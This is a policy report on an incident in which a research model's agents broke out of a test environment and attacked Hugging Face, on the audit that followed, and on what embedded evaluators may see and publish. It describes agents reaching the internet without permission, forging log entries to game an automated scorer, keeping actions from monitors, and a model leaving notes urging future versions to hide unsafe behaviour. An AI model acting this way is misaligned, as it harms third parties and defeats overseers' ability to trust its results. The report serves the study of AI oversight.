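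According to METR, most agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how their test's automated scorer worked than to steal answers. They already had a way to produce the correct answer, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to make cheating appear legitimate. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had inserted while testing one such method. All the forgeries METR found were small and easy to spot, though it noted that better ones would have been harder to detect. METR also could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

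OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR said on the first page of its report that every redaction important to its conclusions was marked in the text. One marked redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. METR's private version contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others.

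After feedback from OpenAI, METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone, but it stood by its substantive claims. It acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected some of its judgement calls during drafting. DeAngelo's model predicts this pressure, and few auditors admit to it in print. The disclosure helps readers, but they still can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without this pressure.

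### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report the same day. It had read METR's drafts and said they informed its analysis, but METR did not see OpenAI's text before publication. Fortune (2026) counted 37 pages in OpenAI's report and 91 in METR's.

The shorter report contains most of the evidence about the company's conduct. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

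OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but no outside investigator checked it. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start of the period under review, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. Either start date excludes the events of May.

The accounts also differ on two points within METR's scope, the first of which is the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas METR thought they mainly wanted information about the scorer. OpenAI came closer to METR's view in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It called the search for solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, but added that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed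 about the grader.

This is probably a difference of emphasis. METR's analysis agents classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. METR had no time to inspect these classifications closely. The emphasis still matters. A developer can protect a set of answers fairly easily, but it has a harder problem if its models work together to deceive the systems that grade them, because it relies on those systems to judge whether the models are safe.

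The two organisations' accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received, but neither organisation explained the discrepancy. OpenAI had a week to address it, because METR sent OpenAI the draft with the third visit's findings on 19 August.

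### Three dismissals

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three alleged that OpenAI's stated reasons were pretexts and that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

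Balesni gave the most specific account. He wrote that OpenAI said in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, but did not say what the breach was.

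Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had accused three safety researchers it fired of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes that report and writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. But these people had no better access to the evidence than anyone else, so their opinion mostly shows how little they trusted OpenAI.

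Nobody has publicly shown what information the three shared, with whom, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same conduct. Nor has anyone shown that METR received anything improperly. The two accounts could both be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while honestly trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against employees it finds troublesome.

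The dispute matters to evaluators because they cannot ask for a record they do not know exists. At OpenAI, the investigators needed employees to explain how the company had assembled the transcripts and what it had left out. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain settings, which may explain why the agents readily took instructions from one another. Another helped them examine almost 19 million stored entries that they had not received directly. Employees who fear for their jobs can answer every question truthfully without mentioning a record the evaluator should have asked for, and the evaluator would probably never notice the omission.

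The dismissed researchers warned in their letter that the firings were already discouraging former colleagues from speaking. That is plausible even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because other employees could not tell exactly which conversations had broken the rules.

OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. METR believed they reached nothing sensitive. A developer that cannot rely on its employees to use agreed channels will probably admit fewer outsiders. Clear written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both sides.

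Balesni's fear about METR had not come true by 22 October. That day METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents and found several new weaknesses. They may have begun the work before the dismissals. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

### What companies and governments did next

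Several parties with more power than METR acted after the Hugging Face attack, but it is much harder to show that they acted because of METR's report.

OpenAI took its first measures before the investigators arrived. It stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training of new models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then OpenAI had read two private drafts from METR, which could have influenced its decisions. But OpenAI attributed its new precautions to the incident and to the abilities of its next model, Astra, and did not credit METR. It paused training again in September, after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top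 AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). METR's report had not covered this new incident.

The best evidence that METR's work reached people with power comes from the US Senate. On 30 September, Chris Painter of METR submitted written testimony on the attack, similar incidents across the industry and how to anticipate more of them. Senator Josh Hawley had already opened an inquiry into OpenAI that month, which *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) presents as a response to the break-in. Senators had METR's evidence available, but nothing shows that METR's report caused the inquiry.

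The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If so, METR's report cannot have prompted the investigation.

California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims.

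The state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, the same number METR published. It may have taken the figure from METR's report, but it also had other sources. Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents, a count that came from what OpenAI told his office. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also relies on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

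METR's report is of limited use for the state's central allegation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. METR's agreement with OpenAI kept it from assessing the company's safeguards, and METR read almost nothing from the weeks when OpenAI received the warnings. On those subjects, the state has to rely on OpenAI's admissions and what it can subpoena.

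OpenAI has used the inquiry in its defence. Responding to the lawsuit, its spokesman Drew Pusateri cited the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" as one of the steps the company had taken since the attack. METR had called OpenAI very forthcoming in answering its questions, but Bonta alleges that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because of its lack of transparency.

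## The terms of embedded evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI

The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and worked from records that OpenAI had selected. An embedded evaluator should see more, because its staff work inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems, records or employees, and have time to learn what to ask for. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators. The arrangements differ greatly, because each company chose whom to admit and what to show them, and kept some control over what they could publish.

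### The September promises

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Reuters reported that he wanted the evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

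Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to do likewise, saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Taken literally, this demanding standard would let an outsider see roughly what the developer's own staff see when they do similar work. Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence", although developers should still be able to protect sensitive information.

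At the end of the month, Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Independent evaluation was one of the accord's four safety measures, but the signatories did not settle how the reviews should work. A developer could therefore keep to the accord with a much weaker arrangement than Amodei or Altman had promised.

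Both companies had already used outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists the subjects they covered for GPT-5, including scheming, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Such tests mostly show what a model can do. An evaluator inside the company can also study how staff trained the model, what it does when they use it, and whether their safeguards would detect misbehavior.

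### The dispute over editorial control

The companies still had to turn their promises into contracts, and their opening positions were considerably less generous than those promises. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators, according to one of Reuters' sources.

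The companies feared that an evaluator's staff would carry proprietary information to a rival. The negotiators discussed having the developer's employees watch the embedded teams, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either measure would make leaks less likely. But employees will speak less freely if a minder is in the room, and an evaluator that may work for only one developer at a time becomes more dependent on it, as DeAngelo's model predicts for auditors with few clients.

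A trade secret may also be evidence of risk. The amount of computation used to train a model, for example, is useful to a competitor and also helps an evaluator judge how far the model has advanced beyond the previous one. Anthropic redacted estimates of this kind from its 2025 sabotage report. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

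Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. Anthropic thus denied that the description applied to METR, but more or less confirmed it for other evaluators.

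OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. At least one recent agreement had been stricter. During METR and Redwood's three-week test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

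That exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August, ending well before OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers. The evaluators found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not checked the patches. An evaluator can evidently improve a developer's safeguards under restrictive terms, but the public has to take much of that on trust.

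Evaluators made their own demands in an open letter with more than 200 signatories and in a proposal that METR published on 14 October. METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. She argued that without agreed standards, developers can use that access as leverage over what evaluators report.

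### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend.

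Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are exceptions. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because METR also works with other developers, though Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share them, after an internal review, when enough is at stake. The architecture exception could matter because METR's reassuring conclusions have relied heavily on the fact that current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. A new architecture might let a model do more of this reasoning without writing it down, and METR would then need to know about the architecture.

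METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover. These terms give METR more freedom to publish than the agreement behind its November study of AI research at Anthropic, under which the company could redact anything non-public. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

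How much of an advance this is depends on what the narrow redaction categories cover. UA.News lists customer data, privileged material and architecture as grounds for redaction, while NDTV lists the same three as limits on what METR may see. If the two lists are identical, Anthropic will seldom have anything to redact, because METR will not have seen the material in those categories. More probably, the redaction categories also include some of what Anthropic calls commercially sensitive, such as figures on training and computing power. McCandlish argued in November that publishing the redacted details would give other developers "a roadmap", and he could make the same argument under the new terms if the categories allow it.

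METR's six staff work separately from their colleagues, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic chose this arrangement instead of forbidding METR to work elsewhere, so METR can keep its other relationships. But the six cannot easily ask a colleague outside the team whether a finding looks odd.

Anthropic says an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to tell when a test has failed because the model was only pretending to share its developer's aims. Independence means owning no shares in the developer and not depending on it for money or operations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which supports its financial independence. METR is less independent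 operationally, since its team works on Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't make its examiners leave.

METR also has the best terms that Anthropic offers, as the only evaluator in the top of three tiers. In the lowest tier, an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may dispute publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is at an early stage, as are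 talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. Caution is reasonable when the subject is biological weapons and the two organisations hardly know each other. But SecureBio has to write a review that Anthropic must approve, knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to grant SecureBio those better terms. DeAngelo described a similar conflict, in which an auditor's interest in keeping a client can weaken its independence.

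### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". Depending on the assessment, they may see intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. Transluce had published its terms on 13 November, so the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on the day of the announcement cannot have prompted the agreements.

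Apollo has the broadest subject. Six of its researchers will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will test: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had earlier disclosed that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

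METR plans two assessments. The first will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The second assessment, which OpenAI described as only preliminarily agreed, would examine the monitors again.

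After training its models, OpenAI tests them for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review those tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the agreement in more detail than any of the other announcements.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help debug them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent check on the company.

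The table compares the terms that the companies and evaluators have announced. A dash means that they have announced no such term, though their contract may contain one.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | — | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Team | Six | Six | — | — | — |
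| Developer's approval of staff | — | — | — | Required; OpenAI screens for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | — |
| Payment | None, by METR's general policy | — | None, by METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Systems and records | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to the four claims | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
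| Employees | May share information as with a colleague | Only those OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | — | — | — |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| Attestation | — | Needed for facts from conversations that Apollo cannot establish itself | — | — | — |
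| Disclosure of conditions | May describe redactions and say whether they were justified | May explain the effect of redactions and refused attestations | — | Will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and the effect on its conclusions | — |
| Escalation | — | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee; Transluce may also go to the committee directly | — |
| Sources | NDTV, Infobae, METR | Mowshowitz, UA.News | Mowshowitz, METR, Boise State Public Radio | Transluce | Mowshowitz, Boise State Public Radio |

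### Models that the public cannot use

At least one of the models Transluce will examine is internal-only, meaning OpenAI uses it but has not released it. Transluce may not publish any results about such models, but it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Suppose Transluce discovers that one of OpenAI's tests for deception works on a released model but fails on a newer internal one, because the newer model recognises the test. Transluce can tell the committee all of this, but in public it can discuss only the released model, on which the test worked. Every sentence of the public report could be true, and the report would still mislead readers about how well OpenAI can detect deception in its most advanced models.

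The restriction covers internal models, for which outside scrutiny is hardest to replace. Anyone can test a released model to some extent, but outsiders can learn about an internal one only from the developer or someone it admits. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR publish findings about that model's behaviour after the attack had become public. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator that noticed the same tendencies before an attack could have warned the committee but not the public.

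The route to the committee is still valuable because managers cannot filter what the directors read, and a board is far better placed than a newspaper reader to make a company change course. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. None of the other announced terms includes anything similar. But outsiders will not know whether the committee acted on the findings, and Transluce does not say whether it may publish the withheld results if OpenAI later releases the model.

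### Facts learned in conversation

Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently.

If an engineer mentions to Apollo's staff that a colleague switched off a monitor for a weekend during a training run, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds it, report it subject to the usual redactions. If the records lie outside the agreed access, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. OpenAI may decline, and Apollo can then say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

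There are decent reasons for such a rule. Employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a developer should not have to answer for every casual remark. An attestation also puts the company on record, so a false one would be much more serious than a false impression from a conversation. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR relied on OpenAI's attestation that nobody had redacted the transcripts.

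But to ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, and if only three of them work on monitoring, OpenAI will quickly guess who talked. After the October dismissals, employees may prefer not to mention the weekend.

Employees outside the approved group have even less privacy. Boise State Public Radio reports that if one of them approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but not an employee who wants to raise a concern without being identified to the company.

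### Employee-level access

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees show evaluators their blind spots.

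The messages matter for a similar reason. An evaluator who can search them may find that staff argued about a safeguard for weeks before a manager wrote the confident paragraph in the official document. An evaluator who sees only the document has no reason to ask about the argument. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been its technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face inquiry. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

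The best evidence for Korbak's view comes from Transluce, which, unlike him, has no grievance against OpenAI. Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo also seems to have asked for more than it got. Its 1 October post, summarised on its website alongside Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), argued that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify a developer's claims about scheming. The pilot's four months with selected models and authorised employees gave deep access in places, but not persistent access. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

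OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. It may withhold data only when sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or threaten its intellectual property. But OpenAI decides which of these reasons applies, and the intellectual-property exception could cover almost anything of interest about a frontier model.

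The lack of a standard is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it does not explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower than those Anthropic gave METR a month earlier, when there was no standard either. Security is a more convincing reason. Admitting four organisations at once increases the number of people who could leak, and OpenAI had good reason to be nervous after the summer. Even so, OpenAI could have honoured Altman's words by giving one of the four the sort of access METR has at Anthropic.

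OpenAI's arrangements are better than Anthropic's in some respects. OpenAI says it does not seek approval over the text of reports, whereas Anthropic requires SecureBio to get its approval. Transluce can go to an OpenAI board committee, and Anthropic has announced no such route for METR. Anthropic also has only one evaluator with deep access, METR, where OpenAI has four looking at different things. If METR's six people all miss a problem, no other evaluator with that level of access to Anthropic will catch it.

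Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but he insists that it does not meet the September commitment. He also notes that OpenAI tied the assessments to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. This may only be a choice of wording, but the accord requires so little detail that OpenAI can probably claim to have kept it, while mentioning the pledge would invite readers to compare it with the programme.

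### How much a clean report is worth

Most of these reports will probably either say that the evaluators found no serious problem or not mention one. How much that should reassure a reader depends on DeAngelo's two probabilities: the chance *d* that the evaluator detects a serious problem if there is one, and the chance *r* that the public learns of a problem the evaluator has detected. Suppose, for illustration, that before any report a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious problem, and that the evaluator never raises a false alarm.

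The reader may see no adverse report because there is no problem, which has a probability of 0.7. Or there may be a problem that the evaluator missed or could not publish, which has a probability of 0.3(1 − *dr*). So the chance of a serious problem, given that no adverse report has appeared, is:

0.3(1 − *dr*) / (0.3(1 − *dr*) + 0.7)

If the evaluator detects 60% of problems and can publish everything, *d* is 0.6 and *r* is 1. The formula gives 0.12 / 0.82, or about 15%, so a clean report roughly halves the reader's initial 30% estimate of the chance of a problem. If only half of the detected problems reach the public, the result is 0.21 / 0.91, or about 23%. If none do, the estimate stays at 30%.

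Halving *d* instead of *r* also gives 23%, because the formula depends only on their product. A clean report would therefore lose as much value if a list of approved employees and a narrow choice of models halved the chance of finding a problem as it would if the developer suppressed half of the adverse findings. The argument in October, however, was mostly about editing.

Disclosing the conditions of a review can repair the damage from suppressing its findings. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reviews, 300 concern a system with a serious problem. The evaluator detects 180 of the problems and misses 120. The developer suppresses 90 of the 180 findings and lets the evaluator publish the rest. Without disclosure, a reader cannot tell the 90 suppressed cases from the 120 missed ones and the 700 systems that had no serious problem. Of these 910 reviews with no reported problem, 210 (23%) concern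 a system that has one.

If the evaluator flags every suppressed finding, without saying what it was, the reader can set the 90 flagged reports aside. Of the 820 that remain, 120 conceal a problem, which brings the figure back to 15%. The flagged reports should alarm the reader, because every one of them conceals a serious problem if there are no false alarms and only suppressed findings are flagged.

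Real flags are less informative because developers also redact harmless secrets. Suppose a flag also appears, for innocent reasons, on a fifth of the 820 other reports. The chance of a problem is still 15% for an unflagged report, but falls from 100% to about 45% for a flagged one. The heavily redacted November study was such a case. METR's new right to say whether a redaction was justified should help, since it lets METR distinguish a trade secret from a concealed finding.

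Disclosure helps less with limits on access. When Transluce reports that OpenAI refused a request, readers learn that *d* was lower than they might have assumed, which keeps them from being falsely reassured. But they still don't learn about any problem the refused records would have shown. If refusals cut *d* to 0.3, the right answer is 23%, however openly the evaluator describes the refusals.

For a problem that appears only in an internal model, *r* is zero for the public under Transluce's terms. It is one for the directors if the committee receives the full findings as agreed. On the same assumptions, the directors can lower their estimate to 15% after a clean report, while the public's stays at 30%. Transluce may say publicly when OpenAI's restrictions have meaningfully affected its conclusions. If it can use that right to signal that it found something in an internal model, the public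 will at least know to ask the committee about it. Otherwise, the public can't infer anything from Transluce's silence about those models.

### Results so far

By late November 2026, none of the embedded teams appeared to have published any results. Transluce had not started, and Apollo had given no starting date. On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR posted a review of another section of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR did not describe the review as the team's work, and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports without employee-level access.

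## Standards for evaluators' independence and their critics

Before Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated terms with individual evaluators, the evaluators had tried to agree on terms among themselves. In December 2025 a group of them published AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations, and in September 2026 they issued an open letter about embedded evaluators. An auditor that depends on its readers' trust has good reason to write such rules, but also has reason to write rules it can meet. Late in 2026 a critic argued that the evaluators had written rules to suit themselves in this way.

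### AEF-1 and its checklist

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to its *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other founding members as METR, the research organisation RAND, Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the Forum an industry group. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites AEF-1 with the Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, as first author and Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among his co-authors.

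AEF-1 applies to a single evaluation, not to an organisation. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally should see its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented.

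Two further rules on independence bar the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and require the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A conflict short of such control therefore does not disqualify an evaluator that discloses it.

A checklist turns these rules into specific questions, which the evaluator answers about its own work. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR included a completed checklist with its Frontier Risk Report, so readers could find the answers without searching the whole text, though they still had to trust METR to answer correctly.

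The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. This gives the standard some outside support, but the office receives technical assistance from METR, whose staff contributed to AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The office has also held a workshop on evaluator independence, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A definition of independence set by a public body would be harder to dismiss as self-serving than one that evaluators helped write.

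### The letter of 18 September

Six days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter setting out what would make them credible. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 200, included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as well as staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

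1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes any payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several evaluators with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
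4. The company does not retaliate, through lawsuits for example, when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions. Evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue if they do.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations. Sensitive data about customers and other third parties is an exception.

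These conditions leave the developer much less control than the industry had in mind a year earlier. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, wrote that outside assessments may help confirm safety claims and supplement a company's expertise "in appropriate contexts". On that view, the assessor assists with the developer's own risk assessment, and the developer decides when.

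The letter is also stricter than AEF-1, because it rules out business ties that AEF-1 would allow if the evaluator disclosed them. But the letter has no checklist. The Forum presented AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and said that far more work was needed.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

On 28 November the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the money and careers behind the Forum's members, by then twelve. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies. The comparison is a reasonable test of independence in appearance, but it doesn't show that any evaluation reached the wrong result. Bak-Coleman says his point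 is about the structure rather than anyone's intentions.

Some people involved in the project responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. He reports no other reply, and this one did not satisfy him. On 3 December, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he searched the standard for loopholes. He observed that nearly all of its 39 references concern AI and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

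His first objection is that the employment question covers only simultaneous work. Someone who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is holding a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission.

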